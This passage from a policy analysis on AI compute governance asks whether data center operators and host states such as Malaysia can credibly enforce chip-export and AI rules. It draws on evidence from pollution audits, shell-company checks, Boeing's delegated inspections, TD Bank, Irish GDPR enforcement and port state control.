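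Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants so that neither auditors nor officials can choose. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors that also call for random assignment. But the same rules refer to audits that a company itself assigns, and leave fees to later guidelines. Companies may therefore still be able to choose and pay their auditors in practice, which was the worst part of the old system. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on an Indian legal blog, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

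A regulator could use the same remedy for auditors who inspect data centers, but not for the operators themselves. Any qualified auditor can visit any plant, but Britain can't assign the Canadian developer to a random data center. It also can't easily replace the customer's payments with money from a central fund.

### Do firms ask who their customers are?

Operators' most basic duty is to know their customers, and the American rule of November 2026 also requires them to look into their customers' owners. Firms that set up companies have had a similar duty for years. Under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, authorities should be able to trace a shell company to its real owner, so firms that sell shell companies are supposed to ask for identification.

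Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identity, in an experiment called Global Shell Games. In 2010 and 2011, they emailed 3,773 of these firms in more than 170 jurisdictions, posing as 21 consultants who wanted to set up a company. Each email gave ordinary reasons, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked about the price and which identity documents the firm needed. If a reply didn't mention documents, the researchers asked again. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) explains that a firm's compliance was judged mainly by whether it asked for the owner's government-issued photo identification.

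IFC Review's *Global Shell Games* reports that, of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any. American firms did especially badly. In the basic version of the experiment, which did not hint at crime or mention the rules, the researchers approached American firms 829 times. Most didn't answer and 106 refused. Of the 108 firms willing to sell a company, three complied fully with the identification standard, 13 complied partly and 92 did not comply, according to EGAP's research brief *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*.

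The American firms were ignoring an international standard, but mostly weren't breaking American law, which did not then require them to identify a company's owners. The result is therefore weaker evidence about firms with a clear legal duty, but it is still a reason to be wary of relying on a duty that exists only in an international agreement.

Untraceable companies were three times as hard to obtain in tax havens as in rich, developed countries. Findley and colleagues give a plausible explanation, based on a database of financial rules in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. In 2000 most tax havens had weaker rules than the large economies, which then pressed them to reform. By 2015 many havens had stricter rules on paper than the countries that had pressed them. A host state's wealth or reputation for good government may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully companies there check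 their customers.

The firms should also have been more careful with riskier customers. Some of the emails suggested a link to terrorism or corruption, and some offered to pay extra. According to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary published by the political science journal AJPS, offering extra money made firms less likely to comply. Suggesting a link to terrorism led to fewer offers of anonymous companies, but it also reduced compliance, and worried firms often didn't answer.

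The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer has to approach before one offers a company without requiring proper identification. In the EGAP figures, 11.1% of ordinary approaches to American firms led to such an offer, which gives a count of about nine. For the customer with a suggested link to terrorism, the rate was 5.75% and the count about 17. A customer can send that many emails in an afternoon. A firm that ignores a suspicious customer protects itself, but the system works only if nearly all firms refuse or somebody reports the attempt.

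Stricter rules did not clearly help. Governments tightened their laws over the following decade, and Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 6,000 firms. They found no improvement and think compliance may have declined, though they describe the comparison as preliminary. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that there was a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures it expected of banks, and that checks too often became a matter of ticking boxes. A 2021 US law required most companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A data center operator near Riyadh would still have to find out mostly for itself who owned a Delaware company.

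A data center operator would at least have more reason to check its customers than a firm that sells shell companies. Such a firm earns between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars from a customer it may never meet, so even an hour of research cuts into its profit. An operator that rents out 10,000 chips can afford investigators, but it also has much more to lose by turning the customer away, and the experiment suggests that firms become less careful when a customer offers more money. The experiment also measured only what firms asked for by email, and some might have required a passport before completing the sale.

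### Who pays the factory auditor?

Clothing and electronics brands commonly hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labor, block fire exits or underpay workers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. By comparing audits of the same factory, the researchers estimated how the number of recorded violations varied with who paid for the audit and who was on the audit team.

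| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Somebody on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Seven more training courses for the best-trained team member | About one more violation |

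Teams with more experience also recorded more violations, although each additional year added less. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Short and colleagues suggest several reasons why teams with women might record more. For example, many factory workers are women, and they may speak more openly to a female auditor. The data can't show which reason is right.

Each effect is small, but they can add up. In the statistical model that Short and colleagues used, the effects multiply. An all-male team that included a returning auditor and whose fee came from the factory would record about 17% fewer violations than a new, mixed team working for the brand:

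1 − (0.92 × 0.96 ÷ 1.07) ≈ 17%

There was little sign that bias in choosing the teams explained the results, although the study was not a randomized experiment. The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability. The brands usually decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base this on a factory's record. Nobody repeated the audits, so the true number of violations is unknown, which is a more serious limitation. If the auditors missed half the violations even when the brand paid, the comparison would not reveal it.

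Payment seems to have had a much smaller effect here than the conflict of interest did in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands usually decided which factories the company would audit, even when the factories paid, so the company had to keep the brands satisfied to get more work. In Gujarat, the plant chose and paid the auditor, and the regulator mostly ignored the reports. If this explanation is right, who can dismiss the checker may matter more than who pays it. In the Riyadh case, the developer chose and pays the operator, which is closer to Gujarat's old system.

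Operators are also likely to deal with the same customers for years. The 4% effect of a returning auditor came from auditors who visited a factory once or twice and then moved on to another. An account manager who talks to the same developer every week has far more opportunity to become friendly with its staff, but also to notice when something changes.

### Boeing's own inspectors

Regulators sometimes delegate checks to employees of the companies they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed Boeing staff to do some inspections and issue some approvals on its behalf. These employees work in a unit that is formally independent within Boeing, but Boeing pays their salaries.

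Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, showed the dangers of delegating safety checks to a manufacturer. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In a 2016 company survey that a House committee later made public, 39% of the responding Boeing employees with delegated authority said they perceived undue pressure. The Justice Department also found that two Boeing pilots had deceived the FAA about the software while the agency was deciding how much training airline pilots would need.

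The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX planes in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The certificate is the last step in production and confirms that an individual plane is safe to fly. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* recounts that scrutiny of the delegation program increased again after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in midair in January 2024. The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's general authority under the program for three years from June 2025.

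The FAA then returned the authority to issue airworthiness certificates to Boeing in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. According to the FAA (2026), the two had comparable findings about production quality over eight months of this arrangement. On July 20, 2026, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 planes.

The alternating weeks were a sensible test, because both sets of inspectors examined the same kinds of planes from the same factories. If Boeing's staff had overlooked defects, they should have reported fewer problems in their own weeks. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and had a strong reason to be careful while it was trying to get its authority back. The FAA's announcement also gave no figures. The test provides little evidence about whether Boeing staff would raise an expensive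 objection to a new design, the kind of judgment that mattered most in the 737 MAX crashes.

The FAA could run the test, and take the work back in 2019, only because it still had inspectors who could do the job themselves. The FAA (2025) planned to use the inspectors' time on earlier stages of production, such as watching critical assembly work. That may be a better use of their time than signing the last form, provided that enough of them keep the skill to take over again.

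Boeing resembles a developer that trains models in its own data center. But an FAA inspector can walk through Boeing's factory and legally keep a plane on the ground, while Britain has no such access or authority in the Riyadh case.

### A bank that didn't look

Banks have to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. This is probably the closest parallel to an operator that watches how customers use its chips. The bank earns money from the customers it reports and has records the government lacks.

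TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, neglected this duty for years and pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking banking law. According to the Justice Department statement reproduced in the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

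The bank's main motive was apparently to save money. Senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets could not rise from year to year even as the bank's profits and risks grew. The monitoring program hardly changed from 2014 to 2022. The bank postponed or canceled improvements, and introduced new services without making sure that it could monitor them. By spending too little on monitoring, it could miss crimes without favoring any particular criminal.

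Some employees helped criminals directly. One network moved over $470 million and gave staff more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing its cash, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 moved. Five employees also conspired with another network that withdrew money from cash machines in Colombia. A data center operator could have a similar problem if one technician with access to its records could hide a customer's activity.

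Regulators knew about many of the weaknesses long before the guilty plea. According to an order from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, TD Bank had paid a penalty in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity connected with a large fraud. Over the next decade, federal regulators and the bank's internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns. In the simple model of an operator's incentives, where the operator reports if *p* × *F* > *G*, *p* was the chance of discovery. TD Bank's case suggests that *p* should be the chance of serious punishment, which can be much lower. A bank that receives warnings for ten years and pays little may reasonably conclude that it can ignore the warnings.

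TD Bank eventually paid about $3 billion in total penalties and had to accept independent monitors, for three years under its agreement with the Justice Department and four under its agreement with FinCEN (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The OCC (2024), the federal agency that supervises national banks, also restricted the bank's growth. This may have been a better penalty than the fine for a company that had put growth first. The BIS threat to withhold future chips could work similarly on an operator that wants to expand.

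TD Bank was probably unusual in how little it monitored, but not in having failed. A deputy secretary at the U.S. Treasury (2024) said that it had put growth and profit before the law "unlike its peers", but Findley and colleagues point out that every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, had at some time been involved in a money laundering or similar scandal.

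Banks have millions of customers to watch, while a data center operator has only a few large ones. The operator therefore has less excuse for missing something, but losing any one customer may also hurt it more.

### Security certificates and AI audits

Private assessors already test the security of cloud services for the US government. A cloud service normally needs approval under a program called FedRAMP before a federal agency uses it. As in Gujarat's old system, the cloud company usually hires and pays its assessors, although the assessors need accreditation and government officials review their work.

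Two incidents at Microsoft show what such approval can miss. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email accounts at several organizations, including the US Commerce Secretary's. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. A government review board concluded in 2024 that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by American "escorts" who often lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for this work.

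Neither incident proves that an assessor was dishonest. Assessors check a service against a list of requirements, and a company can meet them all and still have a serious weakness that the list doesn't cover. Cloud security has no equivalent of the Gujarat experiment, with independent engineers repeating a random sample of assessments, so it is hard to know whether these incidents were exceptional. A regulator that wanted to rely on cloud certificates for AI rules should treat them as evidence that an operator has certain controls, not as evidence that it uses them against a valuable customer.

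There is even less evidence on AI auditors. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias, and to publish a summary. The employer chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers who examined the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months found only 18 audit summaries. Some of the other employers may not have used such a tool, but outsiders could not tell, because the law lets each employer decide whether its tool is covered.

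In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. This is a small sample, and a hiring tool is much simpler than a frontier model. But Gujarat had a similar problem, with about 30% of plants submitting no audit. The quality of auditors makes little difference if the regulator doesn't notice which companies never hired one.

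### When private checkers do well

Some private checkers have a financial reason to be strict. Insurance companies have inspected steam boilers since the nineteenth century, and many American states accept their inspections in place of the government's. An insurer that overlooks a cracked boiler may have to pay for the explosion. A data center operator has no such reason, because it would not normally pay for the damage if someone used a customer's model to attack a power grid. A law that made operators share the liability would give them one, though they might then refuse customers they couldn't assess.

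Reputation can also help. Even under Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to matter more in a market with a few large auditing firms, since each has more to lose from a scandal. The cloud market is similarly concentrated. But Duflo and colleagues add that American experience, such as the failures of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, suggests that reputation is not enough without oversight by a regulator.

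The factory audits also contain some encouraging evidence. Compared with a factory's first audit in the data, the second recorded 0.9 fewer violations, the third 2.2 fewer and the fourth 2.8 fewer. Short and colleagues controlled for returning auditors, so friendlier relations with them are unlikely to explain the whole decline. Factories may have fixed the problems or learned to hide them. In a related paper, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) identify several conditions under which codes of conduct and monitoring are more likely to go with real improvements in labor standards.

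Instruments can replace some of the human checker's judgment. J-PAL reports that factories in Surat now have devices that continuously send particle readings to the regulator. Officials used the readings to run a market in pollution permits, and factories in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than factories outside it. Both groups had the devices, so the reduction came from the market rather than the measuring. But the regulator could hardly have run the market on the old audit reports, in which auditors recorded 93% of plants as meeting the particle limit when most did not.

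### The operator and its largest customer

These cases differ in how much the checker depends on the company it checks.

| Checker | Who chose the checker? | What did the checker risk by being strict? | Closest parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | Future work from that plant and others | Auditor that a developer hires |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random assignment | Nothing; accuracy earned a bonus | Auditor that a regulator assigns |
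| Seller of shell companies | The customer | One small sale | Operator taking on a new, small customer |
| Factory auditor | Probably the brand in most cases | Some work, if the factory paid | Inspector working for a chip maker |
| Boeing's certification staff | Boeing | Their standing with their employer | Developer with its own data center |
| TD Bank | The customer | Higher costs and lost accounts | Operator monitoring many customers |

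None of these firms depended on one customer as heavily as some data center operators do. In Gujarat, an audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client would lose about 7% of its work. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. An operator in that position would risk its survival by cutting off its largest customer, and might be unable to repay its loans for the chips. A fine for failing to cut off the customer could also bankrupt the operator if it were large enough to outweigh that loss.

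A larger operator can report a customer at less risk to itself. Losing a $20 million contract would barely affect Amazon, and a scandal could cost it far more in government business. But the developers that train the most advanced models are likely to be among Amazon's large customers, so its incentive to report is weakest for the customers a regulator worries about most. A regulator could learn a good deal about the risk by asking what share of an operator's revenue comes from each developer.

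The cases also suggest that reliability depends on the type of check. A Gujarat auditor could save money by inventing a pollution reading. An operator can't falsify chip-hours as easily, because they have to match its invoices, its electricity bills and the customer's own accounts. Deciding whether a customer's explanation is believable leaves much more room for wishful thinking, and usually no other records would expose a lenient answer. An operator that can be trusted to count its largest customer's chips may therefore still be the wrong party to decide whether that customer is telling the truth about how it uses them.

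## Do local enforcers know more, or do they side with those they oversee?

Host states need the AI industry for taxes, jobs and investment. They may still look like safer delegates than operators, because government officials usually don't depend on income from the companies they check, as private checkers often do. Local officials know the companies better than a foreign regulator does, can enter their buildings, and have more legitimacy with the public, but their closeness to the companies can make them reluctant to act.

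When a local authority fails to enforce a rule, the remedy depends on whether it lacks the means or the will.

### What counts as capture?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. This is the best-known account of how industries come to control their regulators, although Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. One of his examples was the limits American states had placed on truck weights by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the country,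 states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over long distances, on which trucks were weaker competitors.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue against inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits, because nearly every rule benefits somebody. They also discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to try to get the new federal railroad commission abolished. Olney expected the commission to increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only what Olney predicted, though scholars have often cited it as evidence of capture.

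Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- say what the public interest is, in a way that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry; and
- show that the industry sought this change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

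Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but think that false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake.

Stigler was mostly concerned with companies that wanted rules to keep out competitors. In AI oversight, the greater danger is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They might do this by promising officials jobs or threatening lawsuits, or officials might gradually come to think like the companies they deal with every week. Capture can also be partial. If industry pressure leads a host to overlook half of all violations, its enforcement against the other half may still be worth having.

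This definition leaves out an important case for data centers, in which a government may enforce rules leniently to attract investment, without any company asking it to. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, but the foreign regulator gets the same poor enforcement. Shielding officials from lobbyists would not help, because the officials would be carrying out their own government's policy. The regulator would have to make leniency less attractive to the government itself.

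### Ireland and the technology companies

The European Union has tested local enforcement on a large scale since 2018, when its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads investigations of it for the whole EU. Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so much of Europe's privacy enforcement depends on the Data Protection Commission in Dublin. Ireland has good reason to keep such companies happy because ten large companies pay more than half of its corporate tax.

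The Irish authority has a heavy workload. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it received 16,160 new cases that year, 45% more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734. By the end of the year it had issued ten final decisions and had 87 formal inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border. It had 295 staff and €29 million in funding. In April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, about 18 times its annual funding, for sending Europeans' data to China, but fines go to the Irish treasury.

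*5 years* (2023), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, called Ireland the "bottleneck" of European enforcement. The group did not think lack of funding was the main cause, because the Irish budget was among the five largest in the EU. But hardly any other authority has to lead on so many of the world's largest technology companies, so a shortage of staff could well explain slow investigations.

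A lack of staff is a poor explanation for low fines, because proposing a large fine takes no more staff than proposing a small one. In cross-border cases, the Irish authority must show its draft decisions to the other national authorities concerned. If they object and the two sides cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of all the national authorities, settles the dispute. The law firm Buckley reports the fine first proposed for WhatsApp, and Reuters' *Irish regulator proposes 36 million euro Facebook privacy fine* (2021) reports the one for Facebook. The final fine was far higher in both cases, and in a third about Meta's data transfers.

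| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine after the Board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, what it told users about their data (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalized advertising (announced January 2023) | Up to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of Facebook data to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

Part of the increase in the Facebook advertising case came from the Board's disagreement with the Irish authority about whether the company had a legal basis for using the data. The transfers case is a better test because, according to the EDPB (2023), no other authority disputed the Irish findings that Meta had broken the law. The Austrian and German authorities praised the analysis but, like those of France and Spain, wanted a fine in addition to Ireland's proposed order to stop the transfers.

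The Irish authority argued that a fine would add little deterrence to an order with such serious consequences. It also thought a fine would be disproportionate, because Meta had acted in good faith, using legal mechanisms whose validity was uncertain until a court ruling in 2020. The objecting authorities replied that an order to stop would not punish the past violation. Both positions are defensible, but the case fits a pattern in which the local authority established the facts well and then proposed a penalty that its peers found too light.

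This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The GDPR defines the public interest by calling for fines that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the drafts repeatedly favored the companies, but nobody has shown that the companies caused this. Niamh Sweeney, who had worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, became one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners in October 2025. Critics understandably objected, but her appointment came years after the decisions in the table.

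In the Irish authority's defense, a comment published by Pinsent Masons notes that most of the other authorities agreed with its approach on every draft decision in 2022. A few objections are enough to start a dispute. ICCL calculated in *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) that the Board had overruled 67% of Irish decisions in large EU cases, but there were so few such decisions that one or two more could have changed the figure considerably.

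Less reassuringly, when the Board told the Irish authority to investigate further in three cases, the authority went to court, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers. The EU's General Court dismissed all three challenges in January 2025, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Other authorities can therefore make the Irish authority investigate something it had left out, as well as raise a fine.

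### Fines that nobody has paid

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had collected only €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines it had imposed by the end of 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Irish law bars the commission from collecting a fine until a court has confirmed it, and the companies have appealed most of the large ones, so the small amount collected does not by itself show leniency.

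A delay reduces deterrence less than a lower fine does, provided that the courts eventually uphold the penalty. At 5% interest, a company that has to pay €1.2 billion in five years could cover it by setting aside about €940 million now:

1.2 ÷ 1.05^5 ≈ 0.94

If the company thinks it has an even chance of winning its appeal, the expected cost falls to about €470 million, still far more than the zero in the Irish draft. Appeals may take longer in future because the EU's highest court ruled in February 2026 that WhatsApp could also challenge the Board's part in its fine directly in the EU courts (Law Society of Ireland, *WhatsApp can challenge EDPB decision*, 2026).

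The EU has also tried to speed up investigations. A regulation published in December 2025 sets common procedures for cross-border cases that open after April 2, 2027, according to the law firm Matheson. Mondaq reports that authorities will have 12 months for simple cases and 15 for more complex ones, with extensions possible. Deadlines address delay, but they won't make a lenient authority propose higher fines, and they could tempt it to investigate less. The Board's power to overrule national authorities remains the main protection against leniency.

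### Shipowners choose their own regulator

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a state, which must make sure the ship meets international safety rules. The owner can usually choose the state, and many states earn fees by registering foreign ships, so they have a reason to be lenient. States also authorize private classification societies to inspect ships for them, and the shipowner generally picks and pays the society. The owner therefore has leverage over both the state and the inspector.

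Port states provide an independent check. They can inspect any foreign ship in their ports and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU). In 2025 they detained ships in 4.18% of inspections, up from 4.03% in 2024, and banned 19 ships from their ports, according to the Paris MoU (2026). Inspectors visit riskier ships more often, so the average ship is probably safer than the average inspected ship, and better targeting could raise the detention rate even if ships had not become less safe.

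Port inspectors also find mistakes by the private societies. In 2018 they linked 97 of 566 detentions, or 17%, to the societies' work, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*.

The port states use three years of results to grade each flag with at least 30 inspections. The latest lists put 40 flags on a white list, 19 on a grey list and ten on a black list, according to the shipping magazine Hansa. To avoid condemning a flag for bad luck, they start from a detention rate of 7% and add a margin for chance. For a flag with *N* inspections, the black list begins above

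0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93)

The Paris MoU recorded 44 detentions in 138 inspections of Cameroon's ships from 2023 to 2025, above the limit of about 15 for that many inspections. It also recorded 59 detentions in 205 inspections for Tanzania and 59 in 254 for Comoros. These rates of 23% to 32% are far too high to be due to chance.

A bad grade means delays and expense for the flag's customers, because port states inspect their ships more often and can ban those they repeatedly detain. A good grade therefore helps a flag attract customers. Liberia and the Marshall Islands register very large numbers of foreign-owned ships and have been on the white list for years. So competition for business doesn't have to make a host lax if outsiders check the results and a poor record hurts its customers.

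This works only for ships that need to enter well-run ports. The Asia-Pacific counterpart, the Tokyo Memorandum of Understanding, covers many more of these ships. Its members made a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. But grading flag states does nothing about ships that falsely claim a flag, and Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports a growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates.

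### Inspectors who know where to look

The strongest evidence for local knowledge comes from the same Gujarat pollution regulator that took part in the experiment on private auditors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied the regulator's own inspectors in an experiment with 960 industrial plants. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. If inspectors had been too few or protecting the worst polluters, the extra visits should have made a large difference.

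Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been sending its inspectors where they mattered most. Half of the plants normally got less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. The random visits went more often to plants with little to find. An earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), used 10,000 interactions between the plants and the regulator to estimate that an average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant only about half as much as one in the comparison group.

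Duflo and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare the two ways of choosing which plants to inspect. They estimated that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The regulator mostly used its discretion to target the worst offenders, whereas a captured regulator could have sent its inspectors to harmless plants. However, it was lenient with plants only slightly over the limit.

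The regulator did this with poor information about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Local knowledge was far from complete, though it led to much better choices than chance. The experiment also didn't compare local officials with foreign ones, only inspectors' judgment with a lottery, so it can't show that a well-informed outsider would have chosen worse.

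Random checks are still useful for judging a whole country, as in the earlier example of Malaysia's data centers, and can show whether local inspectors are avoiding certain operators. But the Malaysian authorities might find more violations by choosing which sites to inspect, if they have useful information such as which site draws much more electricity than its declared chips would need.

### Grading the states themselves

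Outside bodies can also check how well local enforcers do their job. In aviation, each state certifies its own airlines, and the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits the states' oversight. ICAO can publish its concerns but cannot ground a plane. The United States and the EU can restrict flights from countries whose oversight they find inadequate, which gives governments a commercial reason to improve.

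Outside regulators have found fault with aviation safety oversight in three of the five countries from which BIS now sees a high risk of chip diversion. In 2015 ICAO reported a serious safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. Thailand created a new aviation authority that year and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. The FAA downgraded Malaysia's safety rating in November 2019, so Malaysian airlines could not add flights to the United States. Malaysia regained the top rating almost three years later.

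The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007. Indonesia's score in ICAO audits rose from about 45% in 2014 to about 80% in 2017, and the EU lifted the last of the bans in 2018. Months later, an Indonesian airline's 737 MAX crashed in the first of two accidents involving Boeing's flight-control software. Investigators blamed the design but also found failures in the airline's maintenance. One crash can't show whether Indonesian oversight had improved. Audits mostly measure whether an authority has the right laws, staff and procedures, and those don't guarantee good work on a particular day.

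Reviews of money laundering controls have had the same difficulty. The FATF sends officials from other countries to assess each state, and puts states with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". Banks then treat business with those states as riskier. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Grey-listing gives states a much stronger incentive than the IAEA's voluntary training of nuclear authorities does.

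Governments respond to it, at least on paper. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its technical standards, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had trouble putting them into practice. The repeated experiment with sellers of shell companies also suggests that practice has lagged, since it found no improvement over roughly the same period. Partly because of this gap, the FATF has rated how well countries' measures work separately from their laws since 2013.

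The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024. It got off partly by strengthening its supervision of companies and its financial investigations. That is encouraging for a foreign regulator that has to rely on Emirati officials, because it shows that the government can build an enforcement system quickly when a poor rating threatens its business. It is weaker evidence of whether those officials would investigate a company as well connected as G42.

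### States that depend on data centers

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of investment in data centers since 2021, an average of about 4% of the country's output each year, so its government could lose a lot by scaring investors away. That figure overstates Malaysia's dependence, though, because much of the money goes to foreign makers of chips and servers, and a finished data center employs few people. Ireland's technology companies provide far more jobs and tax than Malaysia's data centers do.

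Ireland also answers to authorities that can read and change its draft decisions. If Malaysia investigated a data center and decided to do nothing, no international board could reopen the case, and the foreign regulator might never learn of the investigation. Malaysia could therefore be lenient more easily than Ireland, even if it has less reason to be.

The comparison with shipping is also weaker because a shipowner can change flags in days, while an operator cannot move a data center. This gives a host considerable power over the data centers it already has, but the operator can still build its next one in another country or send its customers' work there. A host is probably most tempted to be lenient while it hopes for more construction, as Malaysia does now. British officials also cannot stop a model trained in Johor at a port, as they could a ship, because users can reach it over the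 internet. The closest equivalent to that power is American control over new chips, which explains why Malaysia's ministers listened to BIS.

Gujarat's regulator had a motive to be strict that a host of AI chips may lack, because people in Gujarat breathe the smoke from its factories and can complain to the government. If a model trained in Malaysia helped somebody attack a British power grid, the victims would be in Britain. Malaysian officials do restrict data centers when the harm is local. In 2024 the state of Johor rejected nearly 30% of data center applications because of the strain on water and electricity. A regulator should not assume that Johor would be as strict about harm its own residents would never notice.

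It is not yet clear whether Malaysia is unable or unwilling to enforce foreign rules on chips, because its laws may not have covered the suspected rentals. If it passes the disclosure law it is considering and then acts against small operators but never against a large investor, lack of legal power will no longer be a good explanation for its inaction.

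## Could outside checks make a host's enforcement of AI rules credible?

A host state that goes easy on a data center usually gains something by it, such as investment that would otherwise go to a neighbor. Like an operator that weighs a possible fine against the profit from silence, the host will compare that gain, *G*, with what it risks. Let *d* be the chance that somebody detects the leniency, *s* the chance that punishment follows, and *L* the host's loss if it does, for instance in new chips. A host that cares only about these stakes will enforce a rule honestly when

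*d* × *s* × *L* > *G*

Suppose the chance of detection, *d*, is 0.2 and the chance that detection leads to punishment, *s*, is 0.5. The chance of punishment is then 0.1, so to be deterred, the host must stand to lose more than ten times what it gains. A government that gains $1 billion from leniency would have to risk losing more than $10 billion.

Inspections that doubled the chance of detection to 0.4 would halve the necessary loss, to five times the gain. If punishment were also certain, a loss of two and a half times the gain would be enough. Raising *L* by threatening a larger penalty takes less effort than improving inspections, but a very large threat may lower *s*. If the United States threatened to cut off all chips to the UAE over one hidden customer, Emirati officials could reasonably doubt it, since American companies would suffer too.

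Punishing honest hosts by mistake also weakens the incentive to be strict. If a strict host still has a chance *f* of being falsely accused, strictness reduces its risk by only *d* − *f*, and the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *s* × *L* > *G*. With *f* at 0.1, the loss needed doubles to 20 times the gain. Singapore prosecuted people over suspect servers and still ended up on the BIS list, so other governments may doubt that strictness will protect them.

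### Certifying countries instead of companies

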